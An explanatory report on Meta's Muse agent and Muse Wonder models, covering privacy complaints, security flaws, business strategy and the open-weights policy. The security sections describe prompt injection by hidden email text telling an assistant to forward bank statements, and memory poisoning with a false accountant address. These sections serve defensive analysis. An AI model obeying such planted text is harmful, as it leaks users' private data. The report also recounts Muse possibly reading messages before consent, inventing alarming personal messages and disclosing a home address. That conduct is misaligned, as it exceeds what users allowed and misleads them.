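- the conversation, which would show whether the user agreed, when, and to what;
- Muse's activity log, which should show when it first opened the messages;
- the settings on the device, which would show what access the user had allowed.

The complaint is justified if Muse read the messages before the user agreed, or if the user agreed only to a narrower task. Muse's own explanation is poor evidence either way, because a language model can produce a plausible account of its actions that isn't based on any record of them. The dispute about Android's default setting is even easier to resolve, because someone could install Muse on a new phone and record every set-up screen. They would need to use the public version, because Meta says its employees use different ones.

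### Bank balances: leaked or invented?

Muse had been sending another employee messages about tides and fishing weather when it also sent him balances of $2,722.58 at Capital One and $5,899.57 at Charles Schwab. He had never discussed banking with Muse and feared that the figures belonged to someone else. Colleagues reported getting messages about childcare, career advice and orders that had nothing to do with them.

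A member of Meta's Superintelligence team blamed hallucination, explaining that the app prompts the model between sessions to find something that will engage the user, and that the model sometimes makes something up. He wrote that the inventions tended towards "the most uncomfortable topics", such as money and security. Roberts, Meta's spokesperson, said many of the apparent mix-ups were hallucinations and that Meta had already dealt with them. Ma describes the messages as confirmed hallucinations, but Reuters could not establish whether the balances were real.

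The explanation is plausible, since a model expected to say something useful may well produce a realistic bank update. But a leak from another account could look exactly the same to the recipient. The most direct evidence would be the text in the model's context window when it wrote the message. If that text includes the balances, some part of the system supplied them; otherwise, the model almost certainly invented them.

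Meta could also search the data that other users' agents held at the time, ideally with a program that returns only the number of matches. Suppose balances are spread evenly below $10,000, which allows a million possible amounts. If ten million users had accounts at both banks, about ten would match each figure by chance. The expected number matching both would be 10,000,000 / 1,000,000², or 0.00001, so a match on both would be very strong evidence of a leak.

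### How memory raises the stakes

An agent with lasting memory can keep using a permission, and the information it gathered through that permission, long after the user has forgotten about both. If someone lets Muse read notifications for one errand in September and never changes the setting, Muse will have had access to about 9,000 notifications by December, assuming 100 a day.

Memory also lets Muse reveal information from one setting in another. Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Meta’s Muse AI surprises users* describes a man who asked Muse to sell a keyboard on Facebook Marketplace. Muse agreed to a bad price and gave the buyer his home address. The buyer drove for half an hour and left angry without the keyboard, because Muse hadn't told the man that anyone was coming. Muse can't always keep the address secret, because a courier would need it. It has to decide who should have it and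 when, and it must make more of these decisions as it remembers more.

Much of what Muse learns is about people who don't use it, because users' inboxes contain messages from other people. In *Meta Muse AI agent raises privacy fears for non-users*, Krištopaitytė (2026) points out that these people cannot opt out. Walsh (2026), in the polemical essay *Meta’s Muse AI agent is a commercial surveillance network*, claims that Muse builds profiles of users' relationships and updates them hourly. He also cites a TIME report on internal instructions that had Muse analyse how to influence individuals. An assistant needs some information about the people a user knows, but it needs far less to answer their messages than to influence them.

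Stored details are also valuable to attackers. An attacker who gets into a Muse account may find years of email, saved logins and a record of the user's habits in one place.

### A hidden instruction in an email

If a user has Muse read new emails every morning and deal with anything urgent, a stranger could attempt a prompt injection attack by email. The message might be about a late delivery but include a line in white text on a white background, with instructions for any AI assistant to find the user's latest bank statement and forward it to the stranger. Sheasha describes several defences against this kind of attack.

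Muse reads the email inside an isolated part of its virtual machine. Meta designed the system assuming that an attacker might already control the agent there. Classifiers outside this area inspect the model's inputs and outputs and may catch the hidden instruction. If they miss it, the model may still ignore it, because Meta trained it to recognize such attacks. If the model follows the instruction, the outgoing email must still pass through Sentinel, which the agent cannot override and which should ask the user before the email is sent.

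Sentinel inserts login credentials only as a request leaves the machine, so a hidden instruction can't make the model reveal them. This doesn't stop an attacker from getting Muse to use them.

If *c* is the share of attacks that the classifiers miss, *m* the share of those that the model obeys, and *s* the share of those that get past Sentinel and the user, the overall success rate is

*c* × *m* × *s*.

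With rates of 5%, 10% and 2%, one attack in 10,000 succeeds. But anyone can open a free account and practise on their own agent. If an attacker's best email raised the rates to 50%, 40% and 20%, that email would work 4% of the time.

Under Meta's general guideline for this problem, the "Agents Rule of Two", an unsupervised agent should have no more than two of the following: exposure to untrusted text, access to private data, and the ability to change things or communicate with the outside world. Muse has all three when it handles email, so its safety depends heavily on supervision. Yet Meta deliberately limits how often Muse asks for approval, and a clever attacker will try to make the harmful step look like routine work.

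An attacker can also use Muse's memory to get a harmful action approved. Suppose a stranger's email contains a hidden instruction for Muse to remember a new address for the user's accountant. A month later, the user asks Muse to send the accountant some tax documents, and Sentinel requests approval for the email. Because the user is expecting this request, they may well approve it without checking the address. To prevent this, an agent needs to record where each memory came from and refuse to treat a stranger's email as a reliable source.

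Meta pays up to $130,000 to researchers who demonstrate a prompt injection that affects one user. The size of the reward suggests that Meta takes the problem seriously and doesn't consider it solved.

### Flaws in the Mac app and the virtual machines

Security researchers have also found ordinary software flaws. On 21 September Patrick Wardle, founder of the Objective-See Foundation, disclosed one in the Mac app. Malware already running on the computer could change a hidden setting to redirect the user's dictation to an attacker's server. The app sent its authentication token along with the dictation, and anyone with the token could control the agent. Wardle used a compromised session to locate a linked iPhone in Barcelona and start a Bluetooth scan on it.

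Meta removed the setting within a day, and Wardle confirmed the fix. David Singleton of Meta Superintelligence Labs stressed that an attacker could not exploit the flaw remotely. That was correct, but Wardle noted that criminals often persuade people to paste harmful commands into their own computers. The malware also needed no special Mac permissions of its own, because it could take over an agent that already had them.

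Koebler (2026) reported in *Meta Rushed to Fix Muse ‘VM Escape' Vulnerability Immediately Before Launch* that Meta's engineers had found several flaws before launch that could let an attacker "escape" from an agent's virtual machine and reach the computer underneath, or other users' machines. According to his anonymous source at Meta, at least one flaw could have exposed sensitive internal databases.

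Meta's repair work began on 27 August, less than two weeks before the launch, and lasted a "handful of weeks and weekends", according to an internal post by Meta executives. So some of it probably continued after people had started giving Muse their data. The source called the protections "half-baked" and said that many senior engineers considered a massive data breach inevitable. Meta replied that it was proud of its work to make Muse "safe, secure and private".

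Koebler notes that a rush of security work before a big launch is not unusual, and Meta's engineers found these flaws before the public could use Muse. The source's prediction is harder to assess because it is one person's account of colleagues' opinions. Still, the isolation between virtual machines keeps millions of users' data apart, so a single failure there could do far more damage than a successful prompt injection.

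Employees can connect Muse to work accounts, but Columbus found no central console where a security team could see what it can access. Many companies monitor OAuth grants, the standard records created when a user lets one service act in another, but giving Muse an API key creates no such record. Columbus tested Muse with a personal Google account, so he couldn't tell whether a company's other controls would have detected its activity.

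### Training, deletion and access to data

Meta's rules on training depend on which product someone uses.

| Product | Does Meta train on the user's data? |
|---|---|
| Muse Wonder through the API | No |
| Muse Code subscription | Yes by default, on code and conversations |
| Muse app | Yes by default, on interactions with Muse |

Muse Code's default setting, "contributor mode", gives subscribers more usage in return for their data. They can turn the setting off, and a programmer who subscribes for work should do so before opening an employer's private code.

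When a user tells Muse to forget a fact, it may remain in a transcript or in data Meta has collected for training. Deleting those records does not change the parameters of a model Meta has already trained on them.

The app has no advertising, but that does not rule out Meta using Muse data to choose advertisements elsewhere. Since December 2025, Meta has used conversations with Meta AI, its older assistant, to choose advertisements in most countries.

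Meta's staff could also see users' data if the company allowed it. Singleton said that a later version would offer a "Confidential VM" whose security keys the user holds, so that even Meta could not open the machine, SiliconANGLE reported. Meta planned to release it later in 2026. This would protect stored data, but Sheasha explains that Muse sends some data out of the machine for the model to process. Meta would also have to protect the servers that run the model.

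### Which concerns apply to Muse Wonder

The September complaints involve Muse Spark. The employee received the bank balances in November, the month Meta moved all users to models trained with Muse Wonder's help, so either generation could have produced them. A company that uses Muse Wonder through the API avoids some of the app's problems but has to handle others itself.

| Concern | Where it arises | Does it affect API customers? |
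|---|---|---|
| Reading messages through notifications or the screen | App permissions and the model's choice of method | Yes, if their agent has similar access |
| Invented personal messages | The model and the app's prompts between sessions | Possibly, but they choose the prompts |
| Mixed-up accounts, if any occurred | The app | No |
| Hidden instructions | The model and its surrounding defences | Yes, and they need their own defences |
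| Mac app and virtual machine flaws | The app | No |

Muse Wonder's privacy training should help with cases like the keyboard sale, but it can't repair a flaw in a virtual machine.

### Privacy groups and regulators

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an American advocacy group, criticised Muse on 2 October in *Meta’s Mass Data Collection Is Not A-Muse-ing*. In it, Calli Schroeder warns that the word "agent" may wrongly suggest that Muse has a duty to act in the user's best interest. A human agent, such as a lawyer, usually has a legal duty of loyalty to the client. Paul reports that Meta's terms make users responsible for what Muse does, so users bear the risks of employing an agent without the protection of such a duty.

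Apple changed its operating system in November, after Aten's complaint, to give people more control over how agents use their data. Jamie Dimon, chief executive of JPMorgan Chase, said the bank would not let agents enter customers' accounts and act for them.

Montana's attorney general, Austin Knudsen, is leading a multi-state investigation into reports that Muse profiled users and exposed data such as bank balances, according to MadRobot's *Montana leads a multi-state probe into Meta’s Muse AI agent* (2026). Knudsen has served Meta with a civil investigative demand, a legal order to hand over information before any lawsuit. 96.7 KISS FM's *Montana AG Knudsen Opens Multistate Probe Into Meta's Muse AI Over Privacy* reports that Meta has 30 days to respond. The deadline therefore falls in the second half of December if he issued the demand shortly before the news broke on 24 November. The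 demand is not a finding that Meta broke the law, but it could give the states the internal logs that Reuters would have needed to determine where the bank balances came from.

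## Reception and stakes for Meta's business

Investors welcomed the release despite the privacy complaints. Meta's shares rose about 4% in afternoon trading on 12 October, according to AsiaOne's *Meta releases Muse Wonder AI models to challenge Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). AsiaOne noted the privacy concerns but thought the Muse app could become a lucrative source of new subscription revenue.

Technology reporters such as Fried mostly wrote about Meta catching up. Keverenge placed the models in a race with OpenAI and Google, which were also building agents. Keverenge was most interested in Meta's claim that Muse Wonder Full handles unfamiliar tasks better than expected from the earlier models, because agents often have to work with combinations of goals and tools that were not in their training. Some of the developers whose comments Le Recul read were less pleased.

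### Has Meta rejoined the leaders?

The argument that Meta has reached the frontier rests on speed. Meta began its overhaul only fourteen months before the release, after Llama 4 failed. On 13 October Muse Wonder Full was joint second on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, ahead of OpenAI's flagship, and led the public SWE-Marathon leaderboard. Rivals overtook it within weeks, but they also overtook Claude Opus 5.5, and nobody concludes that Anthropic has left the frontier. On this view, a leading company is one that can keep producing models good enough for the top group. Zuckerberg told analysts on 21 October that Meta was already developing a larger successor, according to an AI-assisted Chinese translation of the call in 东方财富网's *Muse点燃AI增长新叙事！Meta财报会* (2026).

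Sceptics can argue that Meta came close only on a particular set of tests. When Artificial Analysis made its index harder, Muse Wonder Full went from 2 points behind Opus 5.5 to at least 8 behind. Muse Wonder, the model that companies can build on, scored well below GPT-6 Astra and cost more per task. In November, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google released stronger flagships while Meta released the small Muse Ember, so by December customers could choose stronger models than the ones Meta had come close to in October.

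Meta's position as a developer has clearly improved, though the sceptics are right about the models on sale. In April 2025 it had not released a reasoning model, and eighteen months later it was 2 points behind the leader on a broad third-party index. One good result doesn't show that it can keep up, so the successor will be a better test. Zuckerberg promised that a lighter model with Muse Wonder's level of intelligence would follow very soon. If he meant Muse Ember, that model scored below Muse Wonder on the index.

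### Ways of earning money

Training a frontier model is expensive, and the cost is the same however many people use it. Zuckerberg argued on the call that a company with a leading model should therefore sell as much high-margin use of it as it can. Meta has set up an enterprise platform under CJ Desai to do this.

| Source of money | Who pays | Status in late October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Model API | Developers, by the token | On sale, with Muse Wonder |
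| Muse Code | Programmers, by subscription or by use | On sale, with both models |
| Muse subscriptions | People and businesses that want more computing power or better models | On sale since September |
| Commission on purchases | Merchants | Planned |
| Advertising | Advertisers | None in the Muse app, but users can connect Muse to Meta's other services to personalise the adverts there |
| Better internal systems | Nobody directly | In testing |

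Meta has confirmed every row, though the last three are much less certain as sources of income than the first three.

In the short term, Muse Wonder could be most valuable to Meta in advertising, which brought in $63.1 billion between July and September, about 98% of revenue. Zuckerberg said Meta had begun testing whether the model could improve the company's recommendation and advertising systems on its own. A 1% increase in advertising revenue would bring in about $2.5 billion more a year. Ten million people paying $20 a month for Muse would bring in $2.4 billion a year, and most users pay nothing. But outsiders would find it hard to tell how much of any increase in advertising revenue came from Muse Wonder, since Meta improves these systems all the time.

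The evidence for savings is weaker. Meta reported that its Muse models reduced the cost of processing content in offline evaluations, according to EconoTimes' *Meta Reports Offline AI Gains* (2026). Such evaluations use stored data, so a good result is a reason to try the change in the live service but doesn't show that Meta has saved money. Meta may also be able to cut spending by replacing some of its use of other companies' models with Muse Wonder. Its chief financial officer, Susan Li, listed payments for other companies' AI tokens among the main reasons for higher expenses.

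Veiga reports that Meta had 66,775 employees at the end of September, 15% fewer than a year earlier. Muse Wonder can't have caused the decline, because the job cuts came in May.

### Users, purchases and commissions

More than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up Muse by 21 October. Сизов (2026), in *ШІ Muse вже має понад 10 мільйонів користувачів*, noted that this fits an estimate Sensor Tower published the same week. Sensor Tower counted downloads in the United States, which is a slightly different measure, but its estimate makes it unlikely that Meta's number is badly wrong.

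About a quarter of these people, or roughly 2.5 million, use Muse on any given day. Zuckerberg said Muse's retention was more than twice that of Threads, Meta's text-based social network, at the same stage. Threads is a weak benchmark, because it lost many of its first users within weeks of its launch in 2023. He also credited Muse Wonder with better answers, more use and higher retention. This implies that some people already had the model in the app, but Meta had released it only nine days earlier, which is too recent to show much about retention.

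Shopping is the most common use. More than a quarter of users do something related to shopping, and the average order is over $200. In the first week, Meta had to ask the payment company Stripe to raise its credit limits, according to *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse* (Osmonbekov, 2026). These are encouraging signs of demand, but the average includes travel, so a few flights and hotel stays can raise it a lot. People who ask Muse to compare products also may not buy anything.

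Meta plans to charge the merchant a fee when Muse helps to complete a sale. Zuckerberg expects Muse to bring in more per user than Meta's existing apps, which earn "several hundreds of dollars annually" from each American. To see how demanding this is, suppose the target is *R* dollars a year per user, the fee is a share *f* of each sale and the average order is *P* dollars. Each user must then place

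*R* / (*f* × *P*)

orders a year. For $300, a 5% fee and $200 orders, that is 30 orders, or $6,000 of shopping. If only a quarter of users shopped, each of them would have to place 120.

Commissions don't have to supply all the revenue, because Meta also sells subscriptions. In 东方财富网's translation, Zuckerberg added that he meant everything Muse users generate across Meta's apps. If so, the target includes advertising money that Meta already earns from these people. This matters a great deal to investors, because Meta could then meet the target with very little income from Muse itself.

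Commissions also depend on merchants allowing Muse access, and United and Amazon do not. Meta is working with Shopify, Walmart and others on a standard called the Personal Agent Protocol, which would let a customer's agent deal securely with a business's agent, so Muse would no longer have to click through a website made for people. Li admitted that adoption "will likely be uneven", because businesses worry about losing their direct relationship with customers. Their worry is reasonable because, as Osmonbekov points out, Meta would gain influence over which sellers people discover.

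This is a concern for users too. If one shop pays Meta a commission and a cheaper one doesn't, Meta earns more when Muse recommends the first. Search engines and travel sites have the same conflict of interest, but their users can see the other results. Someone who delegates the whole purchase may never learn about the cheaper option.

### The cost of running Muse

Zuckerberg acknowledged that Muse currently needs a great deal of computing power, and Meta has not yet launched it worldwide. He expects Muse to become more than ten times as efficient within a year and highly profitable within several years. *Meta's Muse AI*, by Sunny K S, connects the cost of this computing power with Zuckerberg's wish to start earning money from Muse sooner.

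Meta is building capacity for more than a billion people, a hundred times the number who had set up Muse by October. Even with a tenfold efficiency gain, serving them would cost ten times as much as Muse does now if each person used it the same amount, and more if agents did more for each person, as Meta wants. The efficiency gain therefore makes this expansion affordable only if revenue also grows.

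### Capital spending and the third-quarter results

Meta spent $72.2 billion in 2025 on capital expenditure, which covers long-lasting assets such as servers and buildings. In July 2026 it expected to spend between $130 billion and $145 billion that year (Meta, 2026), and in October it raised the lower end to $135 billion. The midpoint of the new range is nearly double the 2025 figure. These totals cover Meta's whole business, so they don't show how much the Prometheus data centre or training Muse Wonder cost.

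The quarterly figures come from *Meta’s revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion* (Gerut, 2026), except for the last row, which is the sum of the other two.

| | July–September 2025 | April–June 2026 | July–September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital spending | $19.4 billion | $31.0 billion | $34.9 billion |
| Free cash flow | $10.6 billion | $0.8 billion | −$2.1 billion |
| Cash from operations (implied) | $30.0 billion | $31.8 billion | $32.8 billion |

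Free cash flow is the cash a business generates from its operations minus its capital spending. Over the year, Meta's cash from operations grew by about 9% while its capital spending grew by 80%, so its free cash flow turned negative entirely because of the increased spending. Meta can afford this for some time because it had $82.4 billion in cash and securities at the end of September, though its debt was slightly larger, at $83.7 billion.

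Changes in Meta's profit are a poor guide to how its AI business is doing. Meta (2026) reported operating income of $13.0 billion, down 37% because of a $9.9 billion charge for its settlement with American states over teenagers' mental health. Without that charge, operating income would have risen by 11%. Net income more than tripled, but only because an unusual tax charge had reduced it a year earlier.

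In the results, Zuckerberg counts Muse Wonder among the milestones of "this quarter". The quarter ended on 30 September, twelve days before the release, so the results include no Muse Wonder sales and only about three weeks of Muse sales. Meta would probably report any Muse subscriptions under "other revenue" from its apps. That category, which also includes WhatsApp's paid messages, totaled $1.1 billion, about 3% of the quarter's capital spending.

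Companies spread the cost of equipment over its useful life, which delays the effect on profit. If Meta spent $140 billion in 2026 on equipment that lasted five years on average, it would have to deduct $28 billion a year. Muse doesn't have to cover all of this, since the same data centres run Meta's recommendations and advertising, and Zuckerberg stressed this flexibility on the call. But Meta will have to keep making the deduction whether or not people pay for agents. 东方财富网's summary suggests that AI products may start to add revenue in 2027 and that large-scale sales will take longer.

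Melissa Otto, who leads research at S&P Global's data service Visible Alpha, wrote before the results that investors still wanted clarity on how the spending would produce returns. Gerut also gives a forecast of $1.2 trillion in capital spending on technology infrastructure in 2027, but that figure covers the whole industry, not just Meta.

Meta is moving money from virtual reality to AI, and it expects the operating loss at Reality Labs, its headset and glasses division, to narrow to about $15 billion in 2027. It also plans to create a class of non-voting shares in January 2027. Meta could use them to raise money, pay staff or buy companies without weakening Zuckerberg's control, though it said it had no specific plan to raise money.

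### The share price

It is tempting to treat the 4% rise on release day as the market's verdict on Muse Wonder. To isolate the effect of one event, analysts usually subtract the movement they would have expected anyway:

abnormal return = *r* − *βr*ₘ,

where *r* is the share's return, *r*ₘ is the market's return and *β* measures how strongly the share tends to follow the market. If the market had risen 2% that day and Meta's *β* were 1.2, only 1.6 points of the 4% would be left to explain. The rise is consistent with investors liking the models, but the raw figure can't show how much they liked them.

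The share price reaction to the results on 21 October is even harder to interpret, because Muse Wonder was a small part of the day's news. Meta's shares closed up 0.5% before the announcement and were up 5.7% for the year. Veiga reported a further rise of 2.9% in after-hours trading, and Gerut one of more than 5%. Investors were reacting to quarterly revenue about $1.3 billion above expectations as well as to the early figures for Muse. News had also broken hours earlier that a judge in New Mexico had ordered Meta to pay $25 billion over the Cambridge Analytica privacy scandal.

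### From open to closed weights

Meta's need to earn money from its models helps explain why it no longer gives away the best ones. Anyone with enough servers can run an open-weight model and sell access to it. Competition between these hosts pushes the price towards the cost of running the model, which leaves little to pay for training. Meta alone sets the price of access to Muse Wonder.

Wang gives different reasons. *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (Kitson, 2026), citing Bloomberg, reports him saying that Meta generally doesn't open-source its most advanced technology because of security and performance, but wants to keep offering good open alternatives. Security is a serious reason because people can easily remove an open model's safeguards. It is less obvious how keeping a model closed improves its performance.

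Wang's commitment to open source has so far meant releasing older or smaller models. PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) confirms that Muse Spark Open is Muse Spark 1.2. That model was ten weeks old when Meta released its weights on 15 October, and Meta had since released Muse Spark 1.3 and Muse Wonder. Ten weeks is a short wait for a free model of that size, but a long time given how fast AI is advancing.

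Muse Spark Open's licence is also narrower than "open source" usually implies. Meta released the small Muse Glimmer under Apache 2.0, a standard licence that lets anyone use, change and sell the software. For Muse Spark Open, Meta wrote its own licence with "limited commercial terms", under which "many developers" can use the model for free. Meta's strongest models remain closed, so *Meta releases Muse Spark Open weights, reversing its closed course with conditions* (Chen, 2026) goes a little too far in describing the release as a reversal.

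Defenders can still point out that Muse Spark Open lets a company or a wealthy hobbyist run a capable agent without sending any data to Meta, a considerable advantage after the complaints about the Muse app. Meta says the model runs on two Apple Mac Studio computers with 512 gigabytes of memory each. At one byte per parameter, its 816 billion parameters take up 816 gigabytes, so they fit only across both machines. The model uses only 42 billion parameters for each token, and each machine can read 1.2 terabytes from memory a second. If the machines take turns, this allows at most about 29 tokens a second (1,200 / 42), which is faster than most people read.

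Wang also makes a geopolitical case. He expects open-source AI to dominate the industry and wants the centre of its development to stay in the United States. He expects Chinese developers to use Muse Spark Open and welcomes this. However, Artificial Analysis ranked China's Kimi K3.1 Pro as the best open-weight model, which weakens his argument.

Kitson suggests that the release suits the European Union's AI Act, which exempts truly open-source models from some documentation requirements. The exemption may not help Meta much, because it doesn't apply to models that pose a "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. A common estimate of training computation is six operations per active parameter per token, so Muse Spark Open would exceed that threshold if trained on more than about 40 trillion tokens. Meta trained Llama 4 on more than 30 trillion,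 and reinforcement learning adds more computation. The commercial limits in the licence may also disqualify the model from the exemption.

Critics have a stronger argument in Zuckerberg's own words. Kitson contrasts Meta's policy with Zuckerberg's recent suggestion on the *Sources* podcast that it could be dangerous if competitors kept their most powerful models secret. Zuckerberg's August essay also defended wide access to AI as a balance of power. Meta can reply that he meant models that companies keep for themselves, whereas anyone can pay to use Muse Wonder. This is a fair distinction, but a paying customer has much less power than someone who holds the weights. Meta can raise the price of Muse Wonder, change its behaviour or close a customer's account, but it has no such control over downloaded copies of Muse Spark 1.2.
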